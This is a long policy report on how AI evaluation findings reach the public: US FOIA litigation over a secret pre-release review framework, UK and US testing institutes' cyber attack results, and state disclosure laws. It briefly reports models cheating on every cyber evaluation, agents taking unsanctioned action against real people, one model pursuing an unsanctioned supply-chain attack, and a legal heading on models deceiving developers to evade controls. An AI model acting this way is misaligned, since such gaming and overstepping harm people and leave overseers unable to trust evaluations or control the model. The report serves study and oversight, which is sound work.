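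The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) proposes that the agencies finish searching by 15 September and either produce the records or justify withholding them by 30 September. It concedes that such injunctions are uncommon in FOIA cases, but cites several in which judges set deadlines because the records would soon lose their value. In 2005, for example, a judge ordered the Justice Department to produce civil rights records before parts of the Voting Rights Act expired.

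The group pointed to similar deadlines of its own. The legal protections on which GOLD EAGLE relies were due to expire on 30 September, and each new model might go through review before the public could read the framework. California State Senator Josh Becker said legislators could not align a pending AI standards bill with a federal framework they were not allowed to see. Griff Bohm, an investor who supports pre-release review, said investors can put a price on a burdensome rule but not on an unknown one.

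### What the government released

The first records arrived in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 almost entirely redacted pages from OSTP. The pages revealed little except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were part of the correspondence. Marcus does not report which exemptions OSTP cited for the redactions.

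On 15 September the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. The two sides reached an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But on 30 October ONCD wrote on behalf of all four defendants that they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes the index that came with the letter.

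| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

In late August the NSA's deputy director had not confirmed that any company had provided an unreleased model. The records are secret, but their index lists messages showing that officials were clearing partners for early access to at least one covered model and were still writing to developers about it in mid-September. The earliest messages predate the framework and may concern the exceptions that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to certain organisations in June.

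The government offered the draft order as the record on legal authority. This suggests that the four agencies found no separate document explaining the framework's legal basis, although the NSA and the Justice Department were not defendants and may hold one. The index lists no GOLD EAGLE terms. In the documents it reviewed for its 6 November report, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

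### How a court tests a refusal

In a FOIA case, the agency has the burden of proof, and the judge decides afresh whether it may withhold the records. But the requester has to argue about documents it has not seen. The index is meant to reduce this disadvantage. Lawyers call it a Vaughn index after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court decision that required agencies to describe each withheld record and match it to an exemption. Officials usually add sworn statements explaining what harm they expect from release.

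A judge who finds the index and statements inadequate can read the records privately, which lawyers call *in camera* review. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that this power did not extend to classified records, but Congress made clear the next year that it does. Judges do not have to review the records and often rely on the sworn statements alone. The framework is a good candidate for *in camera* review because it is only seven pages long.

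Judges defer more to an agency when it invokes national security. They give "substantial weight" to its sworn account, and courts in Washington generally accept a prediction of harm that is "logical or plausible". A judge who thinks the harm unlikely may therefore still rule for the agency. Judges have less reason to defer on procedural questions, such as who classified a document and when.

Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. *Mead Data Central v. Air Force* (1977), which the group cited in its request, calls for an agency to explain how much of a document is exempt and how the exempt material is distributed through it. ONCD claims in its letter that nothing in the 60 pages can be separated. This is hard to believe of the framework, because its main features, including the access period of up to 30 days, are already public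 in the executive order. The government could respond that redaction would leave only disconnected fragments, which courts do not require agencies to release.

### The group's central argument

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the government has no good reason to withhold the framework from the public when it has already shown it to selected companies and acknowledged that it is not classified. As evidence of the acknowledgement, it quotes an unnamed White House official, who said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". This offhand, anonymous remark is weak evidence of the framework's legal status. The executive order is better evidence, since it describes the benchmark, but not the framework, as classified.

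FOIA has no general rule that a document shown to some outsiders must be released to everyone. The August briefing's value as evidence depends on the exemption. The government needs only one valid exemption to withhold a passage, so the group must defeat all three claimed exemptions to obtain the whole framework.

### Exemption 1: classified information

In an AI evaluation, Exemption 1 could cover the test tasks, the threshold and the results of the NSA's own tests. ONCD claims in its letter that releasing the withheld information could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

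The government's best response to the group is that showing a document to chosen companies does not make it public. Agencies can share classified information with company staff who have security clearances. The classification rules also allow an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it under FOIA, as long as it has not been officially released to the public and a senior official directs the classification of each document individually. The framework could therefore have been unclassified in August and lawfully classified by October, provided it met the usual conditions for classification.

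The way officials shared the records could weaken this claim. If some of the people briefed in August lacked clearance, or if the messages about trusted partners went to ordinary company email accounts, officials were not treating the contents as classified at the time. The judge could ask the government about both points without second-guessing its view of the danger.

To keep its request narrow, the group stated in the complaint that it "does not seek classified information". As a result, if the judge accepts that the framework is properly classified, the group can ask only for the unclassified passages.

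### Exemption 3: other statutes

Exemption 3 protects information that another statute requires or allows agencies to withhold. The agency must show that the statute qualifies and covers the record, but not that release would cause harm.

The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for both the framework and the partner messages. The act protects cyber threat information that companies share with the government. It would fit a developer's report about a new vulnerability that its model had found, but it fits the framework poorly because the government wrote the framework. The government's best argument would be that the text includes threat information supplied by companies, but that would justify removing only those passages. A list of customers doesn't look much like threat information either.

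The NSA has a much stronger statute, the National Security Agency Act of 1959, which protects information about the agency's functions and activities whether or not it is classified. Someone who asked the NSA for benchmark results would probably lose on this ground alone. Apart from classifying the benchmark, the executive order therefore made the testing programme harder to examine through FOIA by giving the leading role to the NSA instead of NIST.

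### Exemption 4: commercial information

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from an outside party, such as a company. To withhold such information, agencies often used to have to show that its release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected this test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual shops received in food stamp payments. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is required.

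A developer's unpublished scores and elicitation software would easily pass this test if the developer supplied them under the confidentiality terms that Executive Order 14409 calls for. A 2016 amendment to FOIA still requires the agency to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. The amendment restores part of the older test, but judges have disagreed about how much.

Scores from the government's own tests are less certain to qualify, because the agency did not obtain them from the developer. Publishing them might still reveal something the developer disclosed in confidence, such as how it built the model. The agency could then withhold those details and release the verdict.

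The government claims Exemption 4 only for the messages about trusted partners, saying that it derived the names from confidential customer lists. The group's argument about selective disclosure is weak here because officials told a developer which customers they had cleared from that developer's own list, so competitors may have learned nothing. The group can argue instead that the clearance is a government decision, not commercial information from a company. The agencies might be able to publish the partners' names without revealing which developer proposed them, although readers could guess some of the connections.

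### Exemption 5: internal advice

Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal communications that a legal privilege would protect in ordinary litigation. In its letter, the government relies on three of these. The deliberative process privilege covers opinions and drafts that precede a decision, attorney-client privilege covers legal advice, and the presidential communications privilege covers advice to the president and his close advisers. In an AI evaluation, the exemption would protect a staff memo recommending that the NSA designate a model. It would not usually protect the final designation, though another exemption might.

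The government has a strong claim to withhold the draft executive order, which predates the president's decision and reportedly discusses legal authority. The framework is harder to withhold as deliberative, since the administration had announced that it was final. The companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Courts have long held that agencies cannot use the deliberative process privilege to hide the rules they apply, because that would create secret law.

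The government could respond that the text is still changing. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) lists the document's "evolving nature" among the reasons given for keeping it secret, and Forlini (2026) reported that the companies had reviewed "the current draft". But if this justified secrecy, an agency could keep a rule secret indefinitely by never declaring it finished. The judge could ask which version officials used to review models, and treat that one as the rule.

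The presidential privilege would help the government more. It can protect final documents as well as drafts, and it covers documents in full, so the agency does not have to separate out the factual parts. It can also cover advice that an agency prepares for the president's advisers. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, therefore overstated the point when he said that ONCD and the other agencies "do not have executive privilege".

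The administration has claimed the same privilege elsewhere. It is withholding a legal memo on the president's acceptance of an aircraft from Qatar, and a White House official told the Los Angeles Times (*Trump administration invokes executive privilege*, 2026) that protecting cabinet secretaries' advice to the president was "standard procedure". CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* describes another case, over a legal memo on military strikes against boats. The judge in that case rejected the claims of attorney-client and deliberative process privilege but was still considering the claim of presidential privilege.

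The framework, however, contains instructions for companies on submitting their models, not advice to the president. In 2013 a Washington judge ordered the State Department to release an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, rejecting the presidential privilege for a document that officials had distributed widely within the government. The August briefing also helps the group more under Exemption 5 than under the other exemptions, because the appeals court in Washington held in *In re Sealed Case* (1997) that the White House had given up its privileges over specific documents that it voluntarily revealed to outsiders. If the companies saw the document dated 31 July, the government will struggle to keep it secret under Exemption 5. The dispute may then depend on whether the government properly classified the framework.

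### What FOIA cannot do

FOIA works too slowly to inform the public before a developer releases a model. The government took 84 days to refuse Protect Democracy's request, even with a lawsuit and a motion for an injunction. Its early access to a covered model lasts at most 30 days. OpenAI released Astra while the request was pending, as Semafor noted. Without a lawsuit, the delay can be far longer. The Justice Department estimated that it would take 620 days to process the request for the Qatar memo.

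An injunction can force an agency to answer by a deadline, but it does not remove an exemption. The group asked the court for either the records or a justification, and the October letter provided a justification. Anyone contesting the review of a particular model would have to learn of the unreleased model, request the records and win the case within weeks. A rule requiring the government to publish a summary of each review would avoid this problem, because nobody would have to request the summary.

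FOIA also covers only records that exist and that an agency controls. If officials chose trusted partners in conversation and never wrote down any criteria, they have no criteria to release, and FOIA does not require them to write an explanation. FOIA also does not cover a developer's own test results if the developer never gives them to an agency.

Finally, FOIA makes no provision for limited release. A judge cannot normally order an agency to show test transcripts to a few cleared experts who promise to keep them secret, because information released to one requester is in effect available to everyone. This is a good reason to withhold working attack steps, but it also prevents independent experts from checking them through FOIA. The judge may be the only person outside the government to read the withheld records, and the judge decides whether the law permits secrecy. A judge who read the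 NSA's benchmark in private could correctly uphold its classification without asking whether the tasks measure a model's abilities well.

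## What the British and American testing institutes publish

Most of what the public knows about government tests of AI models comes from reports that agencies chose to publish, not from freedom of information requests. Two civilian institutes, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, test models before release under agreements with the developers, but neither can block a release. In 2026, AISI published reports on named American models, while the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

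### AISI's reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its results within a week. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model exploits a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

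The other kind of test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a range called Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems. But AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

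AISI's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed at the end of April. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI used 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI saw the result as part of a trend in which hacking ability emerges from general improvements in programming and autonomy.

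Some of these numbers soon changed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports 3 completions in 10 runs for GPT-5.5 instead of 2, without explaining the difference. It also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anthropic had not changed the model's name, so a reader who knew only the April result would have underestimated what "Mythos Preview" could do a few weeks later.

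The table shows what AISI included in its April post on Mythos Preview and its May post on both models.

| Part of the evaluation | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The length and outline of the simulated attack, and the skills that the short tasks test | The individual tasks and their solutions |
| Elicitation | Token budgets, the number of runs and, in May, a remark that the agent software was simple | The prompts, the software itself and whether the developers had removed safeguards |
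| Human comparison | The 20-hour estimate, and the fact that experts had timed over a third of the short tasks | How AISI arrived at the 20 hours |
| Scores | Success rates, completions, average steps and the spread between runs | A margin of error for the number of completions |
| Transcripts | Nothing | The full record of each attack |
| Conclusion | A judgement that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access | Any formal threshold |

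AISI also refers readers to a separate paper for more detail on the ranges. Most of the omissions are easy to defend, but leaving out the state of the safeguards is not, because readers then cannot tell whether the score describes the product customers can use or a version prepared for testing.

### What three completions in ten runs can show

Ten runs are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model completes a task in three of ten runs, its observed success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated by the standard exact method, runs from about 7% to 65%. This interval is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The chance of three or more completions for a model at the bottom of the range, or of three or fewer for a model at the top, is only 2.5%.

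| Completed runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

Suppose a regulator's rule applies to any model that completes the attack at least half the time. After three completions in ten runs, the regulator announces only that the model is below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would complete three or fewer of ten runs about one time in six, so the evidence is weak. The same announcement would be well supported if the model had completed 30 of 100 runs. If the regulator also published the number of runs, readers could judge how strong the evidence was.

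An institute needs much less evidence to announce that a model *can* take over the network, because one genuine completion proves it. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 7% per attempt, ten independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one success, provided nobody notices the failures.

The interval also matters when comparing results. Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 completions to 6 could be partly luck, since two equally capable versions with a true success rate of 45% would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, makes a real improvement more likely.

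These intervals describe how often a model would succeed if AISI ran the same test again. They don't cover uncertainty about other networks, and a company's network may be much harder or easier than The Last Ones.

AISI reported uncertainty more fully when it estimated the rate of progress. For each model, it estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model would complete 80% of the time. In February it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In May it published error bands for each model and showed that leaving out any single model kept the estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also disclosed that only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit.

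### How AISI decides what to release

AISI set out its publication policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), when it was three months old. The document says AISI keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, subject to restrictions on "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". It gives no criteria for choosing that portion. It also says that AISI is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe and is not responsible for developers' release decisions.

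This policy gives AISI wide discretion. In November 2024 its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that AISI had evaluated 16 models in its first year and could not release all the results because they often contained sensitive material. They did not list the models. Six days later, AISI published its first blog post about a single named model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

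Some results come out late or only in combined form. AISI began testing in November 2023 but did not publish its first analysis of trends, which drew on two years of results, until December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. It released its February 2026 estimate of the doubling time in May. Such delays protect developers' unreleased products while still letting the public examine some results later.

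Selective publication can mislead even if every published number is correct. If an institute publishes mostly striking results, progress will look faster than it is, and if it leaves out models whose developers object, those companies will look better than they should. There is no evidence that AISI does either, but outsiders cannot rule it out without knowing how many evaluations it has withheld. Publishing that number each year, with a general reason for each decision, would help a good deal and reveal almost nothing about the tests.

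AISI shares more of its methods than the 2024 policy suggests. It has released its testing software, Inspect, dozens of evaluations, and results that reflect badly on its own work. In July 2026 it reported on its blog that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine test, and in October it examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

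The finding about cheating strengthens the case for letting someone outside the institute read the transcripts, because a model that found a shortcut in the test may score the same as one that carried out the attack. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, made a similar point in an Associated Press report that N+, a Mexican news outlet, carried in Spanish in November 2026. His example was an agent that books the correct flight but makes a huge error along the way, which a tester who looks only at the booking will miss.

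### Britain's security exemptions

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to DSIT's procurement notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Anyone can therefore ask the department for AISI's records under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. When someone asked in September 2024 about a conference AISI was organising, DSIT replied within a week and released part of the information (DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024)). Test results would be harder to obtain because the Act has two exemptions for security matters.

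Section 23 covers information that relates to listed security bodies or that they supplied, directly or indirectly. The list includes MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The exemption is absolute, so the department does not have to weigh the public interest in release or show that release would cause harm. AISI is not on the list, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

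Section 24 covers other information if withholding it is required to safeguard national security. To use it, the department must also show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. For either exemption, a minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence, although the requester can appeal to a tribunal.

The origin of a document can therefore matter more than its contents. Section 23 would protect an attack technique that the National Cyber Security Centre supplied for one of AISI's tests, but also an email in which the Centre suggested a harmless change of wording. If AISI's staff designed and scored a test without the Centre's involvement, DSIT would probably have to rely on section 24. It could make a strong case for withholding the test's solutions, but would find it harder to explain why publishing one more success rate would threaten national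 security when AISI regularly publishes others. Separate exemptions for confidential and commercial information could still protect what the developer supplied.

A requester who disagrees with the department can complain to the Information Commissioner. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), the complainant had asked about the 2024 general election, not about AISI, and the department had cited section 24. The department released some of the information during the investigation, and the Commissioner did not uphold the complaint. Like an American judge, the Commissioner can review whether an exemption applies but not the quality of the tests.

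### CAISI's agreements and the June halt

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The new agreements built on earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

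The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies taking part. Results from classified tests may be harder to publish. CAISI was working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data, which might eventually let outsiders check a result without seeing all the underlying data.

In June, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while it implemented Executive Order 14409, which had put the NSA in charge of designating covered models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports this, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials involved. CAISI was to continue testing and sharing its results within the government.

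The same sources said the White House had ordered CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. Security seems an unlikely reason, since the announcement contained no test results and the press had already covered it. Some officials saw the halt as part of a contest over which agency would control model evaluation. The order could also have been an ordinary attempt to avoid conflicting messages while the government decided who was responsible for what, but this would justify only a short pause.

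### What the American centre has published since

At least one model assessment has appeared since the halt. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI published a joint report on Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs and reached step 17 on average. The most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

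The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University of 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

The joint report is more informative than AISI's Mythos Preview post in some ways. Its charts include 95% confidence intervals, and it states that testers disabled the American models' safeguards. But Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the report does not name those models. Readers can therefore learn that the Chinese model is behind, but not which American model is the most dangerous.

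Before the halt, CAISI had also evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking and reported that they trailed American ones. A report that a foreign competitor is behind is politically easier to publish than a warning about a domestic company's product. The Kimi K3 report also has a less political explanation. Anyone would soon be able to download the model, so publishing its capabilities would reveal little that an attacker couldn't find out directly. AISI's involvement may have helped too, since Washington had not instructed it to stop publishing. One report is not enough to tell which of these reasons mattered.

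The centre has also continued to publish guidance on methods. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That month it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing, as NSA (2026) announced. This guidance may help companies run safer tests, but it contains no findings about what a particular model can do.

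A private partner has published some results instead. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI. Scale ran the test on about 30 models and reported that the best were roughly 67% accurate. It withheld the test data so that developers could not train on it. Publishing through a partner releases some information, but readers then depend on a company that sells testing services to both government and industry.

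### Reporting to the White House

According to the Associated Press report, CAISI had no permanent head in November. A director hired in April had lasted only days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices.

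The N+ version of the report says the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad given the Kimi K3 assessment and the October guidance. But the halt was visible enough that members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or suppress CAISI findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Others argue that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, leaving the centre more influential inside government but less useful to everyone outside it. The risk of suppression would be smaller if CAISI's technical staff could publish a short verdict without political approval, even if the details remained secret.

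Informal reporting should not remove the centre's records from the Freedom of Information Act's coverage, because the centre still belongs to the Commerce Department. But the presidential communications privilege could cover material that the centre's staff prepare for the president's advisers.

### Whether publication has caused harm

The Wall Street Journal and Associated Press accounts of the American halt mention no attack that drew on a published assessment. This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would be likely to notice such an attack and trace it to a report.

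In an invented example, someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a report has helped an attacker. If investigators would trace such help 80% of the time, hearing of no cases should lower that estimate to about 5%. If they would trace it only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 19%.

Some harms from publication would be easier to detect than others. If AISI published working attack code, security companies could recognise it in later attacks. If it published its test tasks, it could check for a suspicious gap between models' scores on those tasks and on new ones. But if a hostile state decided to steal Mythos Preview after reading the report on it, investigators would probably never learn why the state chose that model. The absence of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that publishing scores does not lead to theft, the harm it is most likely to cause.

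The reports are also recent, and they leave out the most dangerous material. If they have led to no known harm, that would support publishing similar summaries, but it would not show that full transcripts are safe to release.

The benefits are easier to see, though still modest. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, set out to compile all the public evidence on whether Anthropic had exaggerated its model's abilities. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, treated AISI's report as independent support for Anthropic's claims. He also repeated Drew Breunig's point that defenders may have to outspend attackers on searching for flaws, because Mythos Preview did better the more tokens it used. Both pieces show outsiders using published test results to examine a developer's claims, though neither shows that anyone's network became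 safer.

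## Redactions and confidential reports in California, New York and Illinois

AISI and CAISI choose which of their results to publish, but three American states require the largest AI developers to publish safety documents about their own models. The same laws let developers black out parts of those documents and send other findings to the state in confidence. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois act first requires developers to publish a safety framework in 2028.

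### What a developer must publish in California

SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, assesses models against them, applies safeguards and protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days.

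The developer must also publish a transparency report on each new model by the day it deploys the model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps the developer took under its framework.

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For biological and other weapons, expert-level help from the model is enough to meet the definition. For cyberattacks, the definition covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight, so a model that makes human hackers far more effective could fall outside it. Amazon's cyber threshold concerns help to a moderately skilled person, so it may produce results that California does not require Amazon to summarise.

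The meaning of "deploy" determines when a developer must publish its California report on a model that goes through the federal review under Executive Order 14409. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation isn't deployment, so a developer can give one to the NSA for 30 days without publishing anything. But giving it to a bank to defend the bank's network does seem to be deployment. If so, the report is due when trusted partners receive the model, perhaps weeks before the general release.

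### Redactions under SB 53

A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with any federal or state law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

In an invented example, a developer reports that its model took over a simulated power company in 9 of 12 runs. The developer deletes the name of the control software the model attacked and adds a note: "Product name removed for public safety, because the manufacturer has not released a patch." Readers learn what is missing and can judge whether the reason makes sense. The developer would find it much harder to justify deleting the success rate, which is of little use to an attacker and reveals nothing about how the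 developer built the model.

Under SB 53, the developer decides what to redact without an official's approval and does not have to file the full text with the state. The advantages are that the developer knows its own secrets best, it can publish on time without waiting for a reviewer, and the state doesn't accumulate dangerous documents that someone might steal. But the developer also has the strongest motive to hide a bad result. Unlike the federal classification rules, SB 53 does not expressly ban using secrecy to prevent embarrassment, though a redaction that only prevents embarrassment would not be "necessary" for any of the permitted purposes.

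SB 53 also sets no date by which a developer must restore what it removed. In the invented example, the reason for the redaction disappears once the manufacturer releases a patch, but the developer can leave the product's name out of the report forever. The retention rule requires the developer to keep the unredacted information for five years but gives no one a right to inspect it.

A developer can also withhold much without redacting anything, because SB 53 requires summaries but does not define how detailed they must be. A developer that writes "the model did not reach our threshold for autonomous cyberattacks" has arguably summarised a result. It has left out the number of runs, the computing budget and how close the model came to the threshold, but it does not have to explain these omissions because it redacted nothing. An unredacted report may therefore be less informative than a redacted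 one. The Attorney General could argue that a very thin summary breaks the law, but the statute gives little guidance on how much detail is enough.

### Reports that only the state sees

Some findings do not have to appear on the developer's website. SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

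This rule partly closes the federal framework's loophole for undisclosed models, and it resembles the America First Policy Institute's proposal for regular reports. But the California summaries cover only the risks of internal use, not everything an unreleased model can do, and they go to a state emergency agency with no obvious expertise in testing AI.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The theft of a model's trained parameters counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign state stole a dangerous model, the developer might have nothing to report under this heading until someone was hurt. A separate heading covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but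 only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only where the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Both kinds of report are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA. The exemption covers the whole report, and the state does not have to show that releasing it would do harm. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such limits on public access. They wrote that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This justifies keeping a report secret during an attack better than it justifies withholding a summary that is several years old.

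From January 2027 the Office must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to achieve because few companies are large enough to fall under these rules. If the Office lists one loss-of-control incident in a year when the press covered one, readers will know which company it was, but if it gives only a total, they will learn very little.

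The annual report does not have to cover the internal-use assessments. The Office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but SB 53 does not give it the same power for the internal-use summaries. The public may therefore never learn anything from these summaries, even in combined form.

### The New York and Illinois versions

New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both repeat California's redaction clause almost word for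 word. The three laws differ more in who can check the developer than in their redaction clauses.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with a right to the unredacted text | None | None | The developer's auditor, from 2028 |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
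| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First annual report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

A journalist or a rival company who doubts a redaction has no good way to contest it in any of the three states. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. California does not expressly bar them, but it leaves civil penalties to the Attorney General. A public records request will not help, because the full text stays with the company and never becomes a government record. FOIA requesters, by contrast, can make an agency defend each refusal before a judge.

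The Attorney General can seek penalties if a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, and an unnecessary redaction could make a document non-compliant. But the California and New York acts do not entitle the Attorney General to the unredacted text. The Attorney General would first need some reason to be suspicious, and would then have to use general investigative powers or obtain the text in a lawsuit.

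New York could improve on this without passing another law. The RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office might, for example, require every summary to give the number of runs, the computing budget and the state of the model's safeguards. This would take developers some time and give them less room to present a result favourably. The office also has more control over the internal-use summaries than its Californian counterpart, because a developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. It may also share those summaries with other government bodies.

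The New York exemption from public records requests may contain a drafting mistake. It refers to internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A requester could argue that the exemption therefore does not cover them. A court would probably treat the reference as a mistake, since the legislature clearly meant to keep the summaries confidential.

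### The Illinois auditor

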